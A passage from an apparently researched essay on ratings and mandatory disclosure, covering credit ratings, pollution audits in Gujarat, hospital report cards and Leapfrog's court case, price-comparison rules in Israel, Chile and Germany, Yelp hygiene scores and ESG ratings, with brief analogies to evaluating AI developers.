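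The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets common standards for the state regulators, has responded with a procedure that took effect in January 2026. Its staff can now challenge a rating that looks at least three notches too generous (a notch is one step, such as from BBB to BBB−). Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this works. They cannot compare a private rating with the loan's market price, as economists do for public bonds, and newspapers and rival analysts cannot criticise ratings they have not seen.

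### Whether investors should pay instead

Returning to charging investors could also bias ratings, because investors have interests of their own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies for investors slanted their ratings according to the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated, presumably because those investors would notice a distorted rating.

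Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that ending issuer-pays would not be enough to make them accurate. An agency that gets its work from a government board has no reason to inflate a borrower's rating, but it may also have no reason to work hard. Lucas thinks revenue from investors might give it one.

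### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to deal with both problems, flattery and lack of effort, in pollution audits. The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the environmental regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system.

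Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. For particulates, they reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent.

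Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The regulator's rules had not changed, so the plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to find out how much they were emitting.

This randomised trial is stronger evidence about who should pay than any of the bond studies. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses. That matters to anyone who wants to copy only part of the design, whether for credit ratings or for outside evaluators of AI models.

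Bond ratings would also be harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can return to a chimney a few weeks after the audit and see whether the first reading was plausible. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so a regulator that wanted to reward accurate agencies might have to wait a decade to identify them.

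## Hospital report cards and rankings

Hospitals should be easier to rate than borrowers, because the result of a heart operation is usually clear within weeks, while a bond may take ten years to default. In 1989 New York State's Department of Health began collecting data on every coronary artery bypass in the state. This operation routes blood around a blocked artery in the heart. Hospitals had to report how ill each patient was beforehand and whether the patient survived the stay.

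### Newsday goes to court

New York's health department wanted hospitals to improve by seeing how they compared, but it was cautious about what it told the public. When it gave the first results to the *New York Times* in 1990, it identified hospitals only by number, and it released their names the next day, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac surgery reporting in NY state*. It kept surgeons' names secret, including that of a "Dr. X" described in the Los Angeles Times' *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* In one year, 17 of every 100 of his bypass patients died, while some colleagues lost fewer than five per 100.

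*Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, sued for the surgeons' figures under the state's freedom of information law. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) recall in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* that the department fought the case because a single surgeon does so few operations a year that chance can distort the death rate. The department lost, and *Newsday* published the figures in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the department's advisory committee on heart surgery voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid the surgeons' identities.

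The department's concern about chance was reasonable. Suppose every patient has a 3 percent risk of dying and an average surgeon operates on 60 a year. In a given year, the surgeon has a 16 percent chance of losing no patients and an 11 percent chance of losing four or more, a death rate over twice the average. Across 200 operations, the chance of a rate more than twice the average falls below 1 percent. In 1992 the department and the doctors agreed to pool three years of data and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time.

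The first newspaper stories ranked hospitals on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which had no statistical or medical significance. From 1992, officials worked hard to explain the figures to reporters, and Chassin and colleagues thought the coverage got much better.

### How risk adjustment works

A raw death rate makes a hospital look bad for accepting very ill patients. New York therefore uses a statistical model, fitted to bypass patients across the state, to estimate each patient's chance of dying from such things as age, heart function and other illnesses. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect if the hospital performed like the state as a whole. The adjusted figure is

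risk-adjusted death rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × state average.

Suppose 15 of a hospital's 500 patients die, or 3 percent, which is above the state average of 2 percent. If the model predicted 20 deaths, or 4 percent, because the patients were so ill, the hospital's adjusted rate is (3 / 4) × 2 = 1.5 percent, which is better than average. At another hospital, with healthier patients, 1.5 percent die when the model predicted 1 percent, so its adjusted rate is (1.5 / 1) × 2 = 3 percent, which is worse than average.

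The model can adjust only for conditions that hospitals record. Suppose a surgeon has had four deaths when the model predicted four, and ten frail patients then come to him. The model puts each one's risk at 20 percent, but he can see that it is nearer 30 percent. If he operates, he should expect a total of seven deaths when the model predicts six, which would raise his adjusted rate from 2 percent to about 2.3 percent. If he refuses, his rate stays the same, and the patients have to find another surgeon or go without surgery.

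A hospital can also improve its score by exaggerating how ill its patients are, since that raises the expected death rate. The department checks samples of the data against medical records. Chassin and colleagues report that expected death rates calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from those calculated from the hospitals' original data.

### Why fewer patients died

Among the 57,187 bypass patients in the state's figures for 1989 to 1992, the share who died in hospital fell from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. The risk-adjusted rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. The death rate later fell to 1.61 percent, about half its level when publication began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT*.

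The raw rate fell by only 21 percent between 1989 and 1992, so about half of the 41 percent decline depends on hospitals' reports that their patients were getting sicker. The audits make it unlikely that hospitals invented conditions, but they would not catch doctors who had begun to write down conditions they used to leave out, because those conditions would be in the medical records too.

Bypass surgery was also getting safer elsewhere. Ghali and colleagues found in 1997 that deaths had fallen by a comparable amount in Massachusetts, which published no report cards. But Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that the raw death rate among elderly bypass patients fell by 33 percent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. If New York's rate would have fallen by 19 percent without the programme, the programme can explain somewhat less than half of the state's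 improvement.

Very little of the improvement can have come from patients choosing better hospitals. According to Chassin and colleagues, hospitals with significantly high death rates in 1989 treated 8.7 percent of the state's bypass patients that year and 9.5 percent in 1993. The share treated at hospitals with significantly low death rates rose from 15.7 percent to 17.0 percent. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) also found that performance had no effect on market share, even though patients who used the latest report to pick a top performer were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. The economist Devin Pope's *Reacting to Rankings* (2008) mentions a partial exception from Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, who found that the few hospitals the state flagged as significantly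 worse than average lost patients, although those it flagged as better did not gain any.

The reports did affect surgeons' careers. Jha and Epstein found that surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. These departures alone would lower the state's death rate if the surgeons' patients went to better surgeons.

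### Whether surgeons turned away the sickest

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues argued that report cards had made patients worse off. A study of bypass patients alone couldn't test this, because surgeons can improve their results by refusing to operate on the sickest. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, since hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack.

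Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published report cards, with other states before and after publication. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards led to patients being treated at hospitals better suited to their condition, but treatment cost more overall and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

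Defenders of the New York reports can point to the state's own data, which showed bypass patients getting sicker. Peterson and colleagues had also found that elderly New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack and less likely to leave the state for one, which would be surprising if surgeons were turning many people away. But the findings are compatible if surgeons operated on more patients in total while refusing some of the very sickest.

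The study by Dranove and colleagues is the better test of whether patients as a whole gained, because it includes people who never had an operation. But only two states published report cards, so anything else that changed heart care there in those years could affect the result. The data also end in 1994, when hospitals had had little time to improve.

### Patients who follow a magazine ranking

Patients, or their doctors, seem to pay more attention to the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which has ranked American hospitals since 1990. Pope studied the period when it listed the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each of up to 17 specialties, such as cancer or heart disease. He used records of all Medicare hospital stays in California from 1998 to 2004 and of a sample of hospitals in other states from 1994 to 2002. This gave him 446 observations, each covering one specialty at one hospital in one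 year. Medicare patients suited the study because they can choose among many hospitals and a hospital can't raise its Medicare prices after climbing the ranking.

Pope compared each hospital's specialty with itself in other years, so permanent differences between famous and obscure hospitals could not explain the result. Moving up one place brought in about 0.9 percent more non-emergency patients. Overtaking another ranked hospital in the same state brought in 6.8 percent more. The average specialty moved about 5.5 places a year, up or down, which implies that its number of non-emergency Medicare patients changed by roughly 5 percent. Pope estimates that the rankings redirected more than 15,000 Medicare patients and $750m between 1993 and 2004. The estimate is rough because he had data on only about a tenth of the rankings, and nearly half of his observations came from California.

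A hospital that opens a new cancer wing may rise in the magazine's ranking and attract more patients, even if none of them read the ranking. Pope tested for this by looking at emergency patients, who rarely have time to compare hospitals. A better wing or a growing local population should increase their numbers too. He found that rank had no significant effect on the number of emergency patients, and his estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one he found for other patients.

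He also checked whether patient numbers rose before the magazine published a better rank, as they might if people had already noticed the improvement. The estimated effect of the next year's rank was less than half as large and not statistically significant. This check is less convincing than the one on emergency patients because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

The magazine also prints a score out of 100, which contains more information than the rank. In 1998 the University of California's San Francisco hospital fell from sixth to eighth for digestive disorders, behind the university's Los Angeles hospital in seventh. A few years later the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but neither hospital changed rank. If readers cared about quality, the two changes should have affected patient numbers equally. Pope found that rank still affected patient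 numbers after he controlled for the score, so people apparently looked at the rank and ignored the score.

His data cannot show whether patients read the rankings themselves or followed doctors who did. He also did not measure whether hospitals improved their care in response.

### Hospitals that improved without losing patients

In 2001 a cooperative of employers that bought health care for their staff published a report comparing 24 hospitals in southern Wisconsin. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared the changes these hospitals made with those at 98 others in the state. They randomly chose some of the 98 to receive a private report on their own performance, and the rest received no report.

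Hospitals in the public report did more to improve the areas in which they had scored badly than hospitals with private reports did. This comparison matters most because both groups knew their results. Hospitals were evidently spurred more by other people knowing about a problem than by learning about it themselves. The Chinese experiment with public and private pollution complaints had a similar result, although the Wisconsin researchers did not randomly choose which hospitals faced publicity.

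In their 2005 follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard and colleagues found that care had improved in the area the public report covered, but market share had not changed significantly. Surveys suggested that the report had affected what local people thought of the hospitals, as managers had expected.

Patients in Pope's study changed hospitals, but there is no evidence that the hospitals improved. The Wisconsin hospitals improved with no detected loss of patients. A loss as small as 5 percent would be hard to detect among 24 hospitals, so the Wisconsin managers may have felt some commercial pressure. But they began improvement work before any such loss could have shown up, and they were worried about their hospitals' public image. A poor reputation can also make it harder to recruit doctors or raise money, and managers may find it embarrassing.

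The type of report probably matters as well. A hospital that scores badly for complications in childbirth knows which department to fix, but one that falls from 12th to 17th in a national ranking may not have done anything worse than the year before.

### The weight of fame

*U.S. News* told readers that it based a third of each hospital's score on a survey of doctors, a third on death rates and a third on other facts, such as the number of nurses per bed. Pope found that in the 2000 results, the survey alone explained more than 95 percent of the variation in scores, and death rates explained less than 1 percent.

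The survey recorded what percentage of doctors named a hospital among the five best in its specialty. Famous hospitals got very high percentages and most others got hardly any, while death rates varied much less. Suppose one component ranges from 0 to 60 points across hospitals and another only from 45 to 55. Even with equal weights, the first would determine nearly every place in the ranking. To make the components count equally, the magazine would have had to put them on a common scale.

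Readers who used the rankings to find hospitals with low death rates were therefore mostly choosing hospitals with good reputations among doctors. While the survey dominated the rankings, a hospital could raise its rank more by impressing doctors elsewhere than by saving a few more patients. *U.S. News* has since reduced the survey's weight.

Raters often disagree about which hospitals are best. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin and colleagues, 2015) compared ratings from *U.S. News*, *Consumer Reports*, Healthgrades and the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades hospital safety. No hospital was a top performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one rater named a top performer, only 10 percent got that rating from another.

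The federal government's star ratings add to the confusion. All 20 hospitals on the *U.S. News* "honor roll" in 2016 were teaching hospitals, which train new doctors. Yet 80 of the 133 hospitals that got only one star from the government that year were also teaching hospitals, as DeAngelis (2016) points out in the *Milbank Quarterly*. She suspects that neither rater properly adjusted for patients' poverty. Before the stars came out, hospitals and their trade association complained to Congress, 60 senators asked for a delay, and the government postponed publication by three months.

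Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. A hospital may treat rare cancers very well but control infections poorly, and a patient who needs a new hip has different priorities from one with a brain tumour. But disagreement weakens the pressure on hospitals, as it does on companies rated for sustainability. A hospital can advertise its best rating and leave out the others, much as a borrower can shop for a credit rating. If four raters independently gave a fifth of hospitals their top mark, 59 percent of hospitals would have at least one top mark to advertise.

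### Hospitals that decline the survey

Raters want some information that no law requires hospitals to publish, so they have to ask for it. They must then decide how to treat hospitals that refuse, just as raters of AI developers must when a company ignores their questionnaire. The federal star ratings leave out hospitals with too little data, which in 2016 meant 937 of about 4,600 hospitals.

Twice a year, Leapfrog gives hospitals a letter grade from A to F based on 22 measures. Some measures come from federal data and others from a voluntary survey. Until 2024, a hospital that skipped the survey could receive the average score of similar hospitals on some measures, which rewarded hospitals that would have scored below average for not responding. For example, if the average for hand hygiene was 90, a hospital that would have scored 60 by answering honestly could score 30 points higher on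 that measure by skipping the survey.

In autumn 2024 Leapfrog stopped using the average to fill in missing scores on four measures: computerised prescribing, bar-code checks on medicines, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene. A hospital with no recent score of its own on a measure instead received the lowest score that any participating hospital had earned on it. The four assigned scores totalled 60 out of 400, compared with 362 for the average participating hospital. The four measures also counted for 31 percent of the grade at a hospital that skipped the survey, against 24 percent at one that took part, because Leapfrog redistributed the weight of other missing answers. If the grade were a simple weighted average out of 100, falling from 362 to 60 would lower a hospital's grade by about 23 points.

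According to a federal trial judge's order attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), 64 percent of hospitals took part in the survey in 2023, and participation rose from 73 to 79 percent after the change. Leapfrog's method gave hospitals a strong reason to answer.

It is unclear whether the grades were accurate, because Leapfrog had done no analysis to show that hospitals that skipped the survey performed worse on these measures. Leapfrog argued that hospitals with good results have every reason to report them, so failing to report is a bad sign. That is reasonable if answering takes no effort, but Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated that the survey takes two weeks of staff time, and a good hospital might decide that it had better uses for that time.

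### Leapfrog in court

In April 2025, five Florida hospitals owned by the Tenet chain sued Leapfrog. They had stopped answering its survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they last took part, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. With the assigned scores, their grades fell from Cs and Ds in spring 2024 to Ds and Fs that autumn.

Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals in March 2026. He found that Leapfrog had broken Florida's consumer protection law by using low grades to force hospitals into the survey, and by leading the public to think those grades reflected the hospitals' performance. Leapfrog's website told readers a grade did not depend on whether a hospital completed the survey. Leapfrog explained the assigned scores on page 16 of a technical document that only about 3 percent of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened.

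The trial also produced some evidence about patients. At one of the five hospitals, West Boca Medical Center, emergency department walk-ins fell by about 15 percent from 2024 to 2025, while ambulance arrivals fell by 3 percent. At Delray Medical Center, walk-ins fell by 7 or 8 percent and ambulance arrivals rose by 6 percent. People in ambulances usually don't choose the hospital, so this comparison relies on the same logic as Pope's comparison of emergency and other patients. The trial evidence is much weaker than Pope's because it came from the chief executives of hospitals that were suing, and the order gives no figures for similar hospitals with good grades. One patient with an open finger fracture left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade.

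It is unclear whether the assigned scores caused the bad grades. Leapfrog's expert testified that the hospitals would have done just as badly without the four measures. The hospitals' expert substituted average scores and got a different result. Middlebrooks wrote that the evidence was inconclusive, but he thought the scores had probably lowered the grades. Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) notes in its title that the hospitals' owner also had poor federal ratings. The Leapfrog Group says that over 400 hospitals declined the survey in spring 2025 and still got better grades than the five that sued.

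Leapfrog's income complicates its defence. Hospitals pay nothing for a grade, but they can pay to use Leapfrog's logos in advertising, and insurers and others pay for its data. According to an internal document in the trial record, more participation would help to justify the price of the data. This conflict of interest is weaker than the one at credit rating agencies, because a hospital cannot buy a better grade. But a hospital will pay for a logo only if its grade is worth advertising, and Leapfrog can charge more for more complete data.

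Middlebrooks ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' grades and stop using the method on them. Leapfrog went further and in May 2026 left about 450 non-participating hospitals nationwide ungraded. It also appealed, arguing in its September brief that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment and that the hospitals would have to prove it recklessly disregarded the truth, according to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026). Large news organisations are supporting Leapfrog, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, Binder warned that the ruling could put every kind of rating at risk, from Yelp's to Moody's.

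That overstates what the judge decided. Much of his reasoning concerns what Leapfrog told the public, and a rater that clearly marked a hospital as "declined to answer" would be in a stronger position. Other parts of the order threaten raters more widely. Middlebrooks wrote that even a score of zero would mislead people about a hospital that did not take part, and that a watchdog has no right to punish an organisation for keeping its data private. If higher courts agree, a rater that relies on voluntary answers may have to publish no score for the organisations it most wants to expose.

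A hospital that expects to do badly can now skip Leapfrog's survey and may get no grade at all, which brings back the old incentive to stay silent. In autumn 2026 Leapfrog gave about 900 hospitals an A and only 38 a D or an F, according to WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026). A law requiring every hospital to report the same measures would remove that incentive, and Leapfrog would no longer need to penalise hospitals for not answering.

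Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, separately sued Leapfrog and Binder in a state court in November 2026, while the appeal was pending, as Gay (2026) reports in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*. According to Vasquez, in *Florida AG Says Hospital Rating Group Gave Failing Scores Without Data*, the complaint alleges that Leapfrog changed its method when it faced a revenue shortfall of about $540,000, and that sales of its logo licences later passed $4m a year. Uthmeier wants the court to order corrective notices and repayments, and to bar Leapfrog from misrepresenting the data or expert approval behind any grade it publishes in Florida.

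## Comparison sites for prices and restaurant hygiene

People choose a hospital a few times in their lives, but they buy food and petrol every week, so they have more chances to use a comparison and less reason to spend an hour on each purchase. A comparison site saves them time by showing every seller's figures in a common format when they are choosing.

San Francisco put its restaurant inspection results online in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *Cities Turn to Social Media to Police Restaurants* (2015), but few people consult the health department before choosing where to eat. In 2013 the scores appeared on Yelp, a review site that diners already used. Under German law, petrol stations have had to report price changes to the competition authority in real time since August 2013, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. The law also has the authority pass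 the prices to information services, which show them to drivers.

### Supermarket prices in Israel

In the summer of 2011, hundreds of thousands of Israelis protested against the cost of living. Parliament eventually passed a law requiring supermarket chains to publish the price of every item in every store. From 20 May 2015, each chain had to upload a file for each store and update it within an hour of any price change. The raw files were hard to use, but by August independent websites were using them to compare the prices of single products or whole baskets.

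Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, measured how prices changed. During the year before the rule took effect, they paid a survey firm to record the prices of 69 products in 61 stores from five chains. They then compared changes in these prices with changes in four groups of prices that the rule had not made more visible.

| Comparison group | Why the rule made no difference to it | Fall in supermarket prices relative to the group |
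|---|---|---|
| The same products in the chains' online shops | Anyone could already see the prices | About 5% |
| 38 other products in the chains' stores | The Israeli Consumer Council already published the prices | About 5% |
| 28 products at a chain of drugstores | The rule exempted drugstores | About 4% |
| 12 products at small grocery shops | The rule exempted small grocers | About 2% |

The lowest estimate deserves some weight because it uses official statistics that the government collected in the same way throughout. For the other three, the supermarket prices came from the survey firm before the rule and from a comparison site afterwards, so differences between the two sources could distort the results. However, 12 products are a small sample of what a supermarket sells.

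Chains had often charged different prices for the same product in different stores, and the press had criticised them for charging more in poor, outlying areas. Soon after the rule took effect, they began charging the same price in all their stores. Ater and Rigbi attribute this to a fear of looking unfair, which retailers confirmed in conversation. Overall prices did not fall noticeably until early 2016, and then mainly at the more expensive chains. They estimate that the average household saved about $27 a month, though the true saving was probably smaller because the prices of popular products fell less.

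### How the prices reached shoppers

Hardly anyone used the comparison sites. Two of the three averaged 21,414 and 16,992 visitors a month, together equal to about 2 percent of Israeli households. The third mainly sold groceries online, and its traffic fell slightly. The government paid for television advertising and offered cash prizes to sites that attracted enough users, but visitors did not keep coming. The sites made their money by selling market data to businesses.

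Journalists made more use of the data. Before the rule, a reporter who wanted to compare supermarkets had to go to the stores and write down prices. In April 2016 the news site Ynet used one comparison site's data to name the three cheapest supermarkets in each of 18 regions, based on baskets of 130 to 210 products.

Rami Levy, a discount chain that did well in journalists' price surveys, quoted them in its advertisements. The share of its advertising budget spent this way rose by 49 percentage points relative to the other chains, which almost stopped running such advertisements. Shoppers have reason to be suspicious when a supermarket advertises ten cheap products out of thousands, but a newspaper survey of 200 products is more convincing. Rami Levy paid to spread the journalists' findings because they helped it win customers.

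It is less certain that the advertisements caused prices to fall. Prices were lower in months when Rami Levy spent more on the advertisements, but a discount chain has more reason to advertise when its prices are low. The researchers also changed their explanation. *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi, 2018), an earlier draft, reported that prices declined as more people used the comparison sites. The published article (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) emphasises advertising and press surveys.

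The comparison sites may have mattered even though few people visited them. Ater and Rigbi interpret their results using a model by Robert and Stahl, in which an expensive shop sets its price just low enough that customers don't think it worth looking elsewhere. If looking elsewhere becomes easier, the shop has to lower its price to keep them from doing so.

### Petrol prices in Chile

The heads of two Israeli supermarket chains had warned that publishing prices might help supermarkets coordinate them. They had obvious reasons to dislike the law, but petrol stations in Chile seem to have coordinated prices in a similar way.

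In 2012 the Chilean government began requiring gas stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of changing them at the pump. The website opened in March with the region around Santiago and covered the whole country by July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used the staggered start to compare stations already on the website with those not yet on it. He measured margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price) in six cities between 2010 and 2013.

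Margins rose by about 9 percent, or 6.5 pesos a litre, with similar increases at all the main brands. The regions joined within five months of one another, which left little time to compare them, and the stations fall into only four groups by joining date. But the estimate stayed between 8 and 11 percent when Luco left out any one city, and it hardly changed when he excluded data from after August 2012.

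Petrol stations' margins rose by about 12 percent in the poorest areas and fell by 4 percent in the richest. Luco had data from a smartphone app that recorded where people were when they looked up petrol prices. Margins were lower where people searched a lot, and once he accounted for searching, income no longer had a significant effect. This is only a correlation, and the app data don't distinguish drivers looking for cheap petrol from station managers checking on competitors.

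Station managers had more reason than drivers to check prices. Luco calculated that a driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save between $8 and $38 a year by going to the cheapest station nearby instead of picking one at random. The average station made an extra $27,000 in 2013.

### Sellers who watch one another

Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) note in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* that disclosure rules have raised prices in some markets and lowered them in others. Luco explains the difference with a model in which both customers and sellers use the published prices.

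Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each make $1,000 a day by keeping their prices high. If one cuts its price, it makes $1,500 a day until the other responds, and then both make $700. The station that cuts its price therefore gains $500 a day at first and loses $300 a day later. If its rival takes 15 days to respond, then over 30 days it gains

15 × $500 = $7,500

and loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, so the cut is worthwhile. If a price website shortens the response to five days, the station gains only $2,500 and loses 25 × $300 = $7,500. It keeps its price high, without the two owners ever having to meet or agree on anything.

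Customers can reverse this result. If so many drivers check the website that a price cut brings in an extra $1,600 a day, or $8,000 over five days, the cut is profitable again. Whether the website raises or lowers prices depends on how many drivers use it and how quickly competitors use it.

*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes roadside signs on Italian motorways that showed drivers the prices at the next four stations, so they didn't have to search. Luco cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta in which margins fell by an average of 20 percent after such signs went up. Motorway stations are a special case because drivers previously knew nothing about the prices ahead, but the contrast with Chile suggests that showing people prices when they are choosing where to buy matters a great deal.

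Sellers can also take a long time to learn how to exploit published prices. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations took twelve years to learn how to run an effective cartel using a disclosure system. The main Israeli results cover only about a year after the rule took effect, so supermarkets may yet learn to do the same.

According to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), German fuel stations came to change their prices more than 20 times a day, which makes it harder for drivers to decide when to fill up. Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a company with 100 German stations, told a trade conference that the reporting system had not meaningfully changed average prices and that companies used software to track their rivals (Forecourt Trader, 2026). He has an interest in the matter, and average prices alone cannot show what drivers would have paid without the system.

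In April 2026 Germany introduced a rule that lets petrol stations raise prices only at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* found that the rule made it easier to search for cheap petrol but raised average margins, though this finding covers only the first two weeks, when energy costs were high. Austria has a similar rule but publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to keep its price low to appear. Sellers can also look up fewer of their rivals' prices.

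### Hygiene scores on Yelp

San Francisco's health inspectors visit restaurants unannounced and deduct points from 100 for each violation. The city does not require restaurants to display their scores, according to the blog post *Dai and Luca (2018) on Restaurant Hygiene Scores* (2020). On 25 March 2013, Yelp began showing the scores of roughly 4,000 restaurants alongside their reviews. The scores were already public, so any effect had to come from where and how customers saw them.

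In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) found that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. The paper's online appendix divides the restaurants at a score of 70. The 12 percent figure measures interest in buying, which may not match the number of meals sold.

The design of the page also mattered. At first Yelp gave the scores little space, and users had to click to see a restaurant's full history. The researchers then worked with Yelp on an alert that popped up only on the pages of restaurants scoring in the bottom 5 percent. Reservations and deliveries at those restaurants fell by roughly 20 percent, according to an early account by one of the researchers in the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media* (2016). The published study, Dai and Luca (2020), confirms that making the information more prominent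 made customers respond more strongly.

*The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure* used data on visits to American restaurants and found that showing a high hygiene score on Yelp reduced demand relative to restaurants with no score shown there. Two randomised experiments suggested that people mistook the score for a rating of how healthy the food was, and assumed that healthy food would be less tasty. A short explanation of what the score meant reduced the problem. These findings are compatible with Dai and Luca's, because a clean restaurant can lose customers while a dirty one loses more. But they suggest that a dirty restaurant's lost customers won't all go to a clean one.

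It is less clear whether kitchens got cleaner. Research by Jin and Leslie, cited in the Manhattan Institute essay, found that hygiene scores improved and food-borne illness fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles made restaurants post their grades. But Ho (2012) found that similar policies in San Diego and New York had no effect on hygiene or illness. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* offers suggestive evidence that New York restaurants with more exposure to Yelp have better hygiene in areas diners can notice, such as food temperature and pests. Official inspections add most where diners cannot see the problem themselves.

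Yelp's reviews can help inspectors too. Boston ran a contest to predict hygiene violations from the reviews, and the winning program would have let the city find the same number with 40 percent fewer inspections.

### Where comparison sites are likely to help

Comparison works best when sellers offer the same thing. A jar of coffee is identical in every supermarket, and petrol is nearly identical at every station, but a hygiene score covers only one aspect of a restaurant, and diners may misread it. Comparison also works better when people buy often, because they can learn which sellers are cheap and soon act on it, and when switching requires little more than a short drive.

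Petrol in Chile met all these conditions, yet margins still rose. Most drivers could save too little to have a reason to search, while each station had only a few rivals' prices to watch. Supermarkets sell thousands of products, which makes their prices harder to coordinate, and Israel had a discount chain willing to pay to tell shoppers who was cheapest. Hygiene scores carry less risk of helping firms coordinate, since a restaurant gains little from knowing its rivals' scores.

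American hospitals must now publish their prices too, but hospital care meets these conditions poorly. Two patients having the same operation may need different care, most people rarely have operations, and changing hospitals may mean changing doctors. An insured patient may also pay little of the difference in price. Employers and insurers buy care for thousands of people, so they have more reason to pay someone to compare the published prices. But hospitals can also see each other's prices, and one that finds a neighbour charging more for the same operation may raise its own price.

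## Environmental, social and governance ratings

Unlike the price of petrol, how responsibly a company behaves can't be looked up as a single number that everyone reads the same way. Investors can instead buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which combine matters as different as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and board independence into one score. The first raters, in the 1980s, served faith-based organisations and other specialised investors. By 2022 there were more than 140 raters worldwide, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

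Investors pay for these ratings, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) point out in *Aggregate Confusion*, so a company cannot shop for a flattering one as a borrower can under issuer-pays. Their spending on ESG ratings rose from $200m in 2014 to $500m in 2018, a figure that Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) cite in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*

### From reports, questionnaires and news to one score

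Large raters such as MSCI and Sustainalytics each employ more than 150 ESG analysts. They read companies' sustainability reports and websites, send questionnaires and follow the news for scandals. The information they collect falls roughly into policies (such as whether a company has a safety policy), outcomes (such as how many workers were hurt) and controversies.

To produce a score, a rater decides which attributes to cover, picks one or more indicators for each, and assigns weights. It also needs a rule for missing data. Some raters will not give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered, however well the company performs, which is similar to how Leapfrog treated hospitals.

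The choice of weights can decide which of two companies comes out ahead. Suppose company A scores 80 out of 100 for emissions and 40 for labour practices, while company B scores 50 and 65. A rater that gives emissions 60 percent of the weight gets

A: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64
B: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 56.

If emissions get only 30 percent of the weight, A scores 52 and B scores 60.5. A ranks higher once the weight on emissions passes about 45 percent, and the rater can't determine from facts about either company whether the weight should be above or below that level. Anyone who grades AI developers on safety has to make the same kind of choice about weights.

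Credit rating agencies have a simpler task than ESG raters because they can eventually check their grades against defaults, while no event proves an ESG score wrong. They also work from company accounts, which have followed increasingly similar standards for a century, whereas companies still have a lot of freedom over what to put in a sustainability report.

Researchers can test parts of a score. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel examined the environmental ratings of KLD, an early American rater that listed each company's "strengths" and "concerns". The concerns summarised past pollution fairly well, and companies with more of them went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

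### How much raters disagree, and about what

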